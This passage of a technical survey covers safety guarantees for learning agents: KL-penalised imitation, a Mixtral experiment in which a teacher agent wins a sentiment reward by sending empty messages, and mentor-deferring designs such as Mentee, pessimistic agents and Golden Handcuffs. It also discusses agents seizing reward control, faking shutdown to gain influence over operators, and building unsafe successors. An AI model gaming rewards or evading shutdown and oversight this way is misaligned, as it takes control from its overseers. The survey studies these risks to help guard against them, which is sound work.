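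Cohen and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent can exploit such errors cheaply. Their model of the supervisor is an idealised Bayesian one called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable policy and halves a policy's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the agent's utility function, ξ the model's probability for the history so far, and v any value below the best attainable. Whenever an event E happens for the first time, there is a policy that achieves more than v from then on, and whose total divergence from the model is at most about

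K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d bits,

where d is a small constant. The supervisor's policy and the length of the run do not appear in the bound.

The proof gives each candidate policy a twin that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues reward above v. The twin's program needs only a few extra instructions. If they take 20 bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's prior weight. Evidence from before E can't distinguish the two, so when E happens, at least about a millionth of the model's total weight is on the prediction that the supervisor will now pursue reward. An agent that pursues reward from then on incurs at most 20 bits of divergence in total, even over a million steps.

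This makes the divergence per step a misleading measure, and it means more training data hardly helps. The data rule out only events that have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

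The theorem shows only that a high-reward policy with a small penalty exists. Concluding that this policy is dangerous also requires the premise that policies with nearly the highest reward are harmful. Cohen and colleagues defend this premise for an agent that could secure its reward permanently by taking control of the reward away from people. Solomonoff induction is also uncomputable, but they argue that a failure in such careful reasoning should worry designers of more practical predictors.

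Other common measures of distance would not help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If this distance were limited to 0.01, the agent could still do something catastrophic one time in a hundred that the supervisor would never do, even if the designers knew her policy exactly. A finite KL divergence from her true policy would rule this out.

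### A teacher who stops talking

The same paper tests part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model. The agent writes a teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model, which is also the base policy, writes the student's. A second model scores how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that score as reward. An episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens, the pieces of words that the model processes.

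The usual constant penalty was hard to tune. The agent ignored a weak penalty once it found a strategy with enough reward, and a stronger one kept it from learning at all. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They did four runs with the smaller budget and three with the larger, and discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

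The trained teacher mostly sent empty messages. An empty message tends to produce an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5, and short exchanges leave room for more rewards. The agent used most of its budget in the first few turns to switch to empty messages, and continuing to send them used almost none. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges.

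An agent that stays within 10 nats of a human conversation partner should stay silent only if people do so in at least roughly one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that teachers in the training data stay silent even that often. If they are right, the agent is further from the people who wrote the data than from the model of those people, though they did not measure this directly.

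GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The 95 per cent margins are 2 to 5 percentage points. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent produced empty messages about as often and the 20-nat agent produced them more often, even though the divergence per token was lower.

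The experiment supports the claim that an agent can switch to simple behaviour that people would not show, with a small, mostly one-off penalty. It does not test whether the highest-reward policies are simple in general, because silence is simple whether or not it earns reward. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian model, and the experiment covers only one task.

### Using the cautious imitator as the base policy

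Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the learned base policy with the imitator's lowest probabilities. As long as the true policy is a leading model, these are never higher than the demonstrator's own. KL divergence rises when the base probabilities fall, so for any agent

KL(agent, demonstrator) ≤ KL(agent, lowest probabilities).

An agent that stays within its budget when measured against the lowest probabilities therefore also stays within it when measured against the demonstrator. If she gives an action probability zero, the cautious base policy does too, so no agent with a finite budget can take that action. Cohen and colleagues describe this as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

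Disagreement between the models now uses up the budget. In the example with three models, the lowest probabilities for a and b are 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 0.8. An agent comes closest to them by taking a with probability 0.625 and b with probability 0.375, but this still uses ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. A budget of 10 nats would last for at most 44 such steps. If the models agree on nothing, every action would exceed any finite budget. The agent must therefore be able to refuse to act, and should then ask the demonstrator.

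The remedy protects only as well as a penalty based on the demonstrator's exact policy. It protects strongly against things she would never do but does little to prevent things she does once in a billion runs, as the earlier calculation with a budget of 1 nat shows. It also limits how far the agent can surpass people, and Cohen and colleagues claim a route only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

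### Objections to the imitator

Readers raised several objections to the imitator when *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* announced it in 2021. The inner alignment problem is the worry that training may select a model that pursues a goal of its own. Such a model could match the demonstrator perfectly until a wrong prediction would serve that goal, so its past predictions would not reveal the goal.

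One reader constructed a case with N candidate policies, only one of them correct, and N decisions that might be catastrophic. At one unknown decision, all the incorrect policies choose the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single incorrect policy differs from the rest. The imitator cannot tell whether the one policy that differs is correct, so it has to query the supervisor at every decision. With a thousand equally likely candidates, it needs about a thousand queries, whereas a predictor allowed to make mistakes would make only about ten mistakes. The reader added that the prior weight of a real person's policy might be below 2^(−10^14).

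Cohen agreed that the number of queries can grow in proportion to 1/w, but considered the case unrealistic. Most candidates are wrong about the demonstrator, and early observations would eliminate large fractions of them at once. Only the true policy and the treacherous candidates would then remain, and the number of queries would depend on the ratio of their weights. If many treacherous candidates erred at the same step, one query would expose them all.

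The critic was still worried about the ratio, because if a full model of a person takes a trillion bits, a treacherous model might well be 100 bits shorter, which would make the ratio about 2^100. Cohen expected treacherous models to be longer, because they have to work out the right prediction and decide when to depart from it. The critic replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, since a short program can generate a long one and run it.

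Another commenter sketched a method that needs fewer queries. Suppose there are only two possible actions, every candidate is deterministic, the malign candidates have total prior weight at most m, and the true policy has weight at least w. The predictor adds up the weights of the surviving candidates behind each action. It acts if all the candidates agree or if one side leads by more than m, since the malign candidates cannot have determined the result in either case. Otherwise it queries the supervisor. At first each query eliminates about half of the remaining weight, and later each one eliminates at least one candidate with weight w or more, so the number of queries is of order log(1/m) + m/w. With m = 1/1,000 and w = 1/100,000, this is on the order of 100 queries, compared with up to 100,000.

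A critic accepted the sketch for deterministic demonstrators but thought there was a significant chance that m/w is 2^100 or more. He also asked whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many such systems might stop at the same time.

The imitator's choices are also hard to compute. If the candidates are all the programs that run in linear time, a computer can in principle carry out the imitator's rule, but it would have to track a vast number of programs. In practice, neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a single network step by step. The commenter who had coined the term "inner alignment" at first objected that the paper assumed the problem away by treating the learner as a perfect Bayesian. He withdrew the objection when others explained that the Bayesian calculation represents the training process, which selects among models that may themselves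 be dangerous. But he still thought that most of the danger lies in how gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

Several networks trained from different starting points could stand in for the leading models, and the agent could ask the supervisor when they disagree. The same commenter doubted that this would work, because there is strong evidence that networks trained by the same process behave alike. If the networks share an error, they will agree, so the agent will not ask. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues were also reluctant to recommend such a group where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all relevant possibilities. They knew of no practical way to approximate the imitator, and no leading language model had been trained on this principle.

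## An optimiser that leaves unprecedented actions to its mentors

An imitator earns little more than the supervisor it copies. An agent that maximises reward can earn more, but it may do so by trying something nobody has tried, where its predictions are least reliable. Cohen and various co-authors have designed agents that maximise reward using what they already know and leave exploration to a mentor. In the stricter designs, only a mentor can be the first to take a new kind of action, and the agent may then repeat it whenever that earns the most reward.

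### Exploring only through a mentor

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee in response to their proof that asymptotically optimal agents try everything. Mentee is Bayesian, and most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over its hypotheses about the environment. It explores only by letting a mentor act for a while.

Before each step, Mentee estimates how far its beliefs about the environment and the mentor would shift if the mentor acted for one step, two steps, and so on. The larger the expected shift, the more likely it is to defer to her. A simpler schedule, such as deferring with probability 1/t at step t, can miss features of the environment that appear only at ever longer intervals.

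Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. If its probability of deferring to the mentor kept returning to some fixed level above zero, it would keep learning forever, which is impossible, so the probability tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. If the mentor performs poorly, Mentee may overtake her.

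The experiment used a ten-by-ten grid where some cells dispensed rewards and others were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor or any of the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. Because this mentor fully satisfied the supervisor premise, the result doesn't show how Mentee would perform with a fallible one.

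Even with a perfect mentor, only Mentee's exploration is safe. Cohen and colleagues warn that it may generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Suppose a delivery robot has a familiar route and notices a shortcut that nobody has taken. It has three hypotheses about the world, which give the two routes different values:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Familiar route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
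| Shortcut is fast | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Shortcut is slightly better | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Shortcut is a trap | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

The shortcut's expected value is about 0.86, so Mentee takes it whenever it is not deferring, despite a 3 per cent chance of ruin.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this danger by designing an agent that ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

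With β at 0.95, the robot keeps the first two hypotheses. The shortcut is worth at least 0.7 under both, so the robot takes it. With β at 0.99, it must also keep the third, under which the shortcut is worth nothing, so it stays on the familiar route. The designers can use β to set how improbable a danger must be before the agent disregards it. Some limit on this caution is useful, because Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Gaskett in which planning for the very worst case did more harm than good.

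Earlier methods for worst-case planning assumed that the agent already knew, at least roughly, how likely each action was to lead to each state. Cohen and Hutter point out that to learn this, an agent would have to observe every failure it was supposed to avoid.

Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent also needs a mentor. At each step, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get if both were right. It defers to her if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero whatever it does. Like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

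Unlike Mentee, it also has a safety guarantee. For any event E that has not yet happened, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most (1 − β)/w_E. Here w_E is the initial probability of a model that behaves identically to the real environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever.

Before E happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the real environment, so the twin keeps a fixed share of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the twin among the models it considers, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another action or, if every action has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor. The guarantee can fail only if misleading evidence makes the true model, and therefore the twin, so improbable that the agent stops considering the twin.

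The designers do not have to describe E, but they must set β very close to 1. Suppose a period of demonstrations has raised the true model's probability to one half, and the twin's description is 20 bits longer, with each extra bit halving the twin's probability. To keep the risk of failure below one per cent, β must then be within about five billionths of 1. The theorem also requires the true environment to be among the agent's models, real rewards to stay above zero, and E to be recognisable within the computing limits the designers set for the models.

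Cohen and Hutter suggest informally that pessimism would also discourage tampering with the reward. An agent may be unable to tell whether its reward is the number an operator types in or the operator's actual satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which it is. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses would judge this plan by assuming that the reward is the operator's satisfaction, in which case the plan earns little. Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter.

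### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* gets a similar effect from an ordinary Bayesian average. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but Ebtekar and Cohen also let the agent's hypotheses include a large negative reward, −L. An agent that has always had good rewards then has much to lose from anything that might lead to −L, just as an employee in "golden handcuffs" is paid too well to risk leaving.

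If L is 1,000 and the robot's third hypothesis is that the shortcut leads to −L forever, the shortcut's expected value falls from 0.86 to about −29. The robot therefore stays on the familiar route without having to ask anyone.

The agent has one or more mentors, and the part that maximises reward, the optimiser, gives up control to them in two cases:

- For safety, a mentor takes over whenever the best value the optimiser can expect is −1 or lower. Values are scaled so that a constant reward of r has value r. Real values therefore lie between 0 and 1, and such a low prediction means that the agent sees a serious chance of −L whatever it does.
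- For exploration, the agent picks a mentor at random with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, and she acts for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the probability at step one million is 1 per cent and she acts for about 230 steps.

The rest of the time, the optimiser acts as if it would never have to give up control.

### Measuring novelty

For this to work, the agent must give −L a substantial probability after something new and a very small one after something routine. The proof measures novelty by stopping complexity, which Vovk and Pavlovic introduced in work on prediction.

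Andreev, Posobin and Shen (2017), in *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited*, explain stopping time complexity with directions for a driver on a long road. "Take exit number N" needs a longer message as N grows. "Take the first exit after the first bridge" stays the same length however far away the bridge is. "Take the last exit before the bridge" is not allowed, because the driver cannot follow it without knowing what comes later.

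The stopping complexity of a history is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at its end, without looking ahead. The first time the robot leaves the building, its history has low stopping complexity even after millions of steps, because "halt when the robot first leaves the building" is a short instruction. A moment in the middle of an ordinary delivery usually has no such short description, so a program has to identify it by something like its step number.

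A program that halts when an event E first happens is only slightly longer than K(E), the length of the shortest program that can recognise E. A program that halts the hundredth time E happens also has to specify the number 100, so stopping complexity tends to rise as an event becomes familiar. Few moments can be highly novel, because fewer than 2^n moments in any one history have a stopping complexity below n bits, as Andreev and colleagues show. For n = 10, that is fewer than 1,024 moments, however long the history.

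### Why the optimiser never goes first

The safety proof builds worlds that turn bad at a chosen moment:

1. As in Solomonoff induction, each extra bit in a world's program halves its prior weight.
2. Take a world that fits the history so far and a program that halts exactly at the present moment. A short, fixed instruction combines them into a new world. It behaves like the original until the program halts, then gives −L forever.
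3. The new world has so far behaved exactly like the original, so no evidence counts against it. If the instruction and the halting program together take k bits, worlds of this kind have a combined probability of at least 2^(−k).
4. If −L forever has probability d, no policy can be worth more than 1 − (L + 1)d. With L = 1,000, this is −1 or lower as soon as d reaches 0.2 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to the history extended by a proposed action. If the action would cause a simple event E for the first time, a short program halts at that point, so the value after the action is −1 or lower. The optimiser will choose another action if one has a value above −1. If none does, a mentor takes over. Ebtekar and Cohen conclude that if

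L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that does not depend on E or L, the optimiser never triggers E before one of the mentors does.

This result is in some ways stronger than the pessimistic agent's. It holds with certainty, and it assumes nothing about the real environment because the proof concerns only the agent's own prior. A single value of L also covers every event that is simple enough.

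The parallel argument in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also relied on uncertainty about what follows something new, but the agent there could exploit that uncertainty, whereas here it restrains the optimiser.

### What the guarantee costs

A mentor would be of little use if the agent kept calling on her for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the safety rule applies, over the agent's whole existence, is at most

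L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where w is the initial weight of the true environment. Here the true environment does have to be among the agent's hypotheses, and its rewards must never be negative.

The bound holds because each time the agent expects a negative reward and none comes, weight shifts towards hypotheses that did not predict one. The true environment's weight starts at w and can never exceed 1, so the probabilities the agent gives to a negative reward on the next step add up, on average, to at most ln(1/w). For its expected value to fall to −1, the agent must give negative rewards an average probability of at least 1/L over its planning horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The formula combines this minimum with the ln(1/w) limit.

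With γ = 0.99, L = 1,000 and w = 2^(−100), the logarithm is about 69.3, so the bound is 1,000 × 100 × 69.3, or about 7 million steps. At one step per second, that is 80 days of a mentor's time, spread over an unlimited run.

But L = 1,000 gives very little protection. It covers only events for which K(E) + C is at most 9 bits, since 10 bits would require L to be 1,024. Each extra bit doubles the L required, and with it the bound on safety deferrals:

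| K(E) + C, in bits | L required | Bound on safety deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.1 million |
| 11 | 2,048 | 14 million |
| 20 | about 1 million | 7.3 billion |
| 50 | about 10^15 | about 8 × 10^18 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 9 × 10^33 |

Even a dozen characters of ordinary text take about 100 bits. Ebtekar and Cohen do not give a value for C, which depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. The last column contains upper bounds, so the true numbers may be far smaller, but no theorem shows that they are.

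Exploration takes up more of the mentors' time in a long run. With γ = 0.99, the expected number of exploratory steps in the first T steps is at most 25 · T^(2/3) · ln T. This bound is about 7 per cent of the first 10^12 steps and less than 1 per cent of the first 10^15.

In return, the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor. In the capability theorem, the agent's shortfall at each step is the value the best mentor would achieve from the agent's present position minus the value of what the agent does, or zero if the agent is doing better. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps is of order T^(2/3) · ln T, so the average shortfall tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter proved only that their agent catches up eventually, not how fast.

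The constants are again very large. With the same values as before and a single mentor, the bound rules nothing out for about the first 2 × 10^25 steps. Its main term grows with the square of L, so each further bit of protection makes this period about 64 times longer.

The comparison also starts from the agent's present position, so, like asymptotic optimality, it does not protect against traps. The agent's safety depends instead on the result about precedent.

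### From precedent to safety

The result about precedent is a transfer theorem, so it becomes a safety guarantee only with a supervisor premise:

- Transfer theorem: if E ever happens, a mentor is in control the first time.
- Supervisor premise: no mentor ever causes E while in control.
- Conclusion: E never happens.

The premise has to hold without exception. Suppose the mentors at a chemical plant occasionally release untreated waste into a river when a tank is about to overflow. After the first release, the action is no longer unprecedented, and the optimiser may soon be free to release waste whenever this increases its reward. A quantilizer can raise the probability of such an action above its level under the base policy only by a bounded factor, but the Golden Handcuffs theorem gives no such bound.

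Adding mentors can raise the agent's performance, which is measured against the best of them, but it can also weaken safety, because any mentor can set a precedent. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest making the agent more capable by using more powerful or adventurous mentors, if formal verification can establish that those mentors are safe.

The premise must also hold in the situations where mentors take over, including those created by the agent's earlier actions. An example Cohen and Hutter give for their pessimistic agent shows why this matters. A mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. An observer considers two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it is slightly biased towards heads. E is the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent certain of the bias.

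If the mentor makes every choice and the observer starts with even odds, the probability of E is at most about 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent chooses heads more than half the time, however high β is, so E is certain to happen. Yet their safety theorem implies that with β close to 1, the agent probably does not cause E itself. So the mentor probably makes the final choice that convinces the observer, after the agent has brought the observer close to certainty. Her low risk of causing E when she acts alone does not carry over to when she works with the agent.

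The choice of E also matters, because both theorems require that a program can recognise E from the history up to and including the latest action. "The agent has opened both valves at once" is a simple event of this kind. A worker's death two days later is different, because it first appears in an observation. When that observation arrives, any next action completes the event, so the optimiser leaves that action to a mentor. The theorem still holds, but the mentor takes over only after the worker has died.

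The designers could instead define E as any action that will lead to a death. However, the program that recognises E would then need enough knowledge about the world to predict the consequences of actions. This would make K(E) large, and L would double with each bit of K(E). The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain for dangers that can be recognised from the actions alone.

The same drawback applies to the most natural boundary, that the agent never does anything the mentors would never do. Ebtekar and Cohen show that their agent respects this boundary if short programs describe the mentors. But a human mentor is unlikely to have a short description. If describing one took a trillion bits, L would be a number with about 300 billion digits.

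### Limits of the design

Nobody can build the Golden Handcuffs agent as defined, because its prior includes every environment that a program can simulate and no algorithm can always decide whether the safety rule applies. The pessimistic agent can use a restricted set of models, but Cohen and Hutter concede that it is practical only when this set is very simple. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the same restriction could protect their agent against events that a program can recognise quickly, though the resulting algorithm would still be very slow.

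Ebtekar and Cohen hope that existing machine-learning methods can approximate the design, and cite work that attributes the success of deep neural networks to their resemblance to this kind of Bayesian inference. But the safety proof relies on the agent predicting a reward, −L, that never occurs. A network trained only on real experience would tend to learn that −L has a negligible probability everywhere, including after new events, where safety depends on the agent giving it a higher one. The designers would have to find some other way to keep the probability from becoming negligible there. The paper reports no experiments, and Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments will have to show whether any value of L gives both acceptable safety and performance.

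The agent also misses beneficial new events, because stopping complexity measures how simply a moment can be picked out, regardless of how dangerous it is. Finding the first cure for a disease could trigger the safety rule as easily as causing the first explosion. If L is large enough, even an uneventful step can trigger the rule because its number has a very short description.

The agent may still outperform its mentors by making better use of what they have already done. In the coin example, the pessimistic agent chose the better option more often. Cohen and Hutter also suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real on the evidence available to them. They expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to exploit such patterns. This argument is informal, as they acknowledge.

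Another limit is that the optimiser might interfere with the mentors' control over it. Ebtekar and Cohen compare their design with an agent that plans as if its shutdown button did nothing. Such an agent has no reason to protect the button. But it may learn that its operators scrap machines that don't shut down, and so pretend to shut down whenever they press it. Since pretending reduces its reward, it may then seek influence over the operators. The Golden Handcuffs optimiser likewise plans as if no mentor will ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen expect this optimiser to be more robust than that agent, because the handover depends on the optimiser's own predictions and the mentor can then redirect it or shut it down.

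That control extends only to the original agent. The optimiser might create a successor without the safety rule, and a mentor who later took over the original could be unable to stop the successor. The theorem about precedent would rule out such a successor if no mentor had ever created one and a short enough program could recognise the act of creating one. But people who work with computers start new programs all the time, and it may take many bits to specify what makes one of them an unsafe successor. Ebtekar and Cohen leave preventing unsafe successors to future work.

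## Showing that a supervisor is safe before relying on it

To rely on the theorems about agents, designers still have to check a claim about the supervisor. The claim may be as strict as Kosoy's condition on traps or as loose as a limit on the probability of one event. Designers can try to prove it, test it or infer it from records, but each method can support only some kinds of claim.

### Proof, and the model behind it

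The supervisor can be a simple program, rather than a person, that takes control when a learning machine gets close to danger. In *The Actor-Advisor*, Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2019) call such a program a backup policy and use one to protect a robot that learns to drive on a table. When the robot gets too close to the edge, the backup policy turns it until it no longer faces the edge.

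A backup controller can be much simpler than one that does the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) describe an automatic instructor that rescues a learner from a set of trigger states. The instructor does not need to know how to do the task, just as a parent who cannot ride a bicycle can still catch a child who falls off one. The paper proves that the learner stays safe if the trigger states include every unsafe state and every state from which one action could lead to an unsafe state, since the learner then triggers a rescue before it can do damage.

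A cart driving towards a wall shows how to prove that a controller is safe. Let d be the cart's distance from the wall in metres and v its speed in metres per second, and suppose that its brakes slow it by b metres per second every second. The cart needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so its safety margin is

m = d − v²/(2b).

While the cart brakes, d and v²/(2b) both fall at the rate v, so m stays constant. The cart therefore stops before it reaches the wall if m is positive when the controller starts to brake.

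The states where m is zero or more form a control-invariant set, meaning some choice of actions can always keep the system inside it. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, use a general test for such sets that Nagumo published in 1942. The test requires that, at every point on the boundary, the system can move inwards or along it. The braking cart passes because it moves along the boundary.

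A shield is a program that lets the learner choose its own actions as long as the system can stay inside the safe set. Suppose the shield checks ten times a second, the cart's braking deceleration b is 5 metres per second squared, and the cart can accelerate at no more than 2 metres per second squared. A cart travelling at 10 metres per second could cover 1.01 metres and reach 10.2 metres per second before the next check. It would then need 10.4 metres to stop. At this speed, the shield therefore lets the learner accelerate if the wall is at least about 11.4 metres away, and brakes if it is closer.

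This proof covers every state in the safe set, including states that the learner reaches by behaving strangely. It also shows that the probability of a collision is exactly zero, but only in the model. If the floor is wet and b is really 4, a cart that accelerated at the last permitted moment needs 13 metres to stop. It has only 10.4 metres, so it hits the wall at about 4.6 metres per second.

The designers now have to trust the model instead of the supervisor, including its figures for the brakes, the sensor and the delay between checks, and its assumption that nothing else is on the track. This is often an improvement, because engineers can measure a brake more easily than a driver's judgement. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that designing a rescue may require approximate, local knowledge of how the system behaves. They assume that their rescues always work, and point out that aircraft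 stall prevention and collision avoidance offer "near-absolute safety". However, a near-absolute record is evidence that failures are rare, and doesn't prove that rescues always work. In their experiments, training with imperfect rescues was still three orders of magnitude safer than training with existing methods.

Proving that a controller is safe also does not show that it is useful. A controller that always brakes is safe but too unhelpful to count as a sane advisor.

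Most of these proofs need a known model of the system's motion, which is hard to obtain for a robot that acts on camera images. Ahmed and colleagues avoid such a model by building a set of positions from which the robot can see and recognise its goal. They assume that the robot can move in any direction at any time, so a recovery controller can always return it to this set. Their "execution guarantee" is only that the robot's policy will match its best observed success rate. On a real robot arm in an uncluttered scene, one policy succeeded in 55 to 62 per cent of attempts by itself and in 85 to 87 per cent with the recovery controller, so it still failed about one time in seven with the guarantee in force.

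Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, describe their safe set as empirical. They learn it from about 500 simulated runs per task, and it applies only while objects stay within 5 centimetres and 30 degrees of their expected positions. Such a set needs the same sort of evidence as a human supervisor does.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a supervisor fails each independent trial with probability p. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−3), or 5 per cent, when p = 3/n. After n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A supervisor with a higher failure rate would pass this test at most 5 per cent of the time.

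| Failure rate to support | Trials without a failure | Time at one trial a minute | Chance of failure in 10,000 queries at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 days | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 5.7 years | 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 570 years | 0.01% |

The last column shows that even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high if the agent asks often. Over 10,000 queries, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^10,000, or about 1 per cent. To support a failure rate of one in a million for a surgeon, testers would have to watch her perform three operations a day for about 2,700 years.

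A single failure during testing raises the upper limit on the supervisor's failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Testers cannot restore the lower limit by replacing the supervisor until one passes. If 20 candidates all have a failure rate of 3/n, each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent.

No number of trials can show that the failure rate is exactly zero, because a supervisor with a failure rate of 1/(20n) still has about a 95 per cent chance of passing n trials. A Bayesian who starts with some belief that the rate is exactly zero can become more confident of it, but the trials barely distinguish zero from one in a trillion. Testing therefore cannot establish Kosoy's condition on traps, or Ebtekar and Cohen's premise that no mentor ever causes the event. Someone who believes these premises must have another reason, such as a proof or a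 physical limit on what the supervisor can do.

Testing suits theorems that accept a small probability of failure, but how much it shows about the agent depends on the theorem. Suppose the supervisor completes three million whole runs without causing a catastrophe, which supports a limit of one in a million on its risk per run. Under the reward theorem of Plaut and colleagues, the agent's risk is then at most one in a million plus the theorem's error term. For an agent that may diverge from the supervisor by 1 nat of KL divergence, the simple formula from earlier gives a much weaker limit of (1 + ln 2)/ln(10^6), or about 12 per cent.

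Testers can save effort by concentrating on dangerous situations. If only one run in 1,000 involves danger, 3,000 successful trials in dangerous situations support a failure rate of at most one in 1,000 in those situations, and so at most one in a million overall. But this assumes that the testers know every kind of dangerous situation and how often it arises. All of these calculations also assume that the supervisor will be used under the same conditions as in the test.

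### Average performance from past data

Designers often have years of records of a supervisor's performance. These records are good evidence of average performance, because every run provides information about the average, but a rare disaster may not appear in them at all. If the average reward in each run lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, shows that about 15,000 independent runs are enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the true average is at most 0.01 below the observed one.

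Several methods use a supervisor's known average performance as a baseline. High-confidence evaluation uses her records to estimate how a different policy would have performed. It weights each recorded run by the run's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under hers. If the new policy makes each of 20 recorded actions twice as likely, the weight is 2^20, or about a million, so one run can dominate the estimate. The records also give no direct evidence about actions she never took.

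Conservative exploration lets an agent try something new only while its total reward is sure to stay above a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned. Suppose the baseline is a machine operator who earns a reward of 0.9 per hour, and the agent must keep at least 90 per cent of that. After copying the operator for 1,000 hours, the agent has earned 900 and needs only 810, so it can try an unknown action for an hour. If that action wrecks the machine, the agent earns nothing more, and about 111 hours later its total falls permanently below the required share. The simplest version of the method does not account for this, because it assumes that an action affects only the current round.

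Safe policy improvement changes the baseline only where the records contain enough examples. With high confidence, the new policy's average reward is then at most slightly lower than the baseline's. But average reward can rise even as disasters become more common. Suppose the baseline averages a reward of 0.90 per run and causes a disaster in one run in 1,000. A new policy causes a disaster in one run in 100, and its reward is 0 in those runs and 0.92 in the rest. Its average is about 0.91, so it counts as an improvement even though it causes disasters ten times as often.

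The designers could give disasters a large negative score so that the average reflects them. Suppose a disaster scores −1,000 and any other run scores at most 1. An average of at least 0.9 then implies that disasters happen in at most one run in 10,000. But the wider range of scores makes the average harder to estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality now requires about 150 million runs to establish it to within 0.1. Sharper inequalities need far fewer runs, but under any of them, n runs without a disaster are still compatible with a disaster rate of about 3/n.

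Turchetta and colleagues also criticize learning from past data more generally. They argue that it makes strong assumptions about the environment and about the policy that produced the data, and that these assumptions are hard to satisfy and impossible to verify in practice.

### Demonstrations chosen for their safety

It may be easier to find safe examples than a supervisor who is both safe and skilled. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses one set of demonstrations that are safe but may be slow, another set that are effective but may be unsafe, and a larger unlabelled collection. The learner imitates the effective demonstrator as closely as it can while staying within the safe demonstrator's support, which is the set of state-action pairs that have a nonzero probability of occurring when the safe demonstrator acts.

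The safety theorem assumes "pointwise soundness", which means that every pair in this support is safe in the real environment. The demonstrations need not cover everything that is safe. But because the assumption applies to everything the demonstrator might do, a sample with no unsafe pairs is not enough to establish it.

The proof uses a classifier that compares the safe demonstrations with the unlabelled data. An ideal classifier gives a score of zero to any pair in the unlabelled data that the safe demonstrator would never produce. If the real classifier's scores are everywhere within ε of the ideal ones, any threshold above ε excludes all such pairs. The designers set the threshold by rejecting roughly a fraction κ of the recorded safe pairs, those with the lowest scores. The theorem requires

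κ > κ₀ + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

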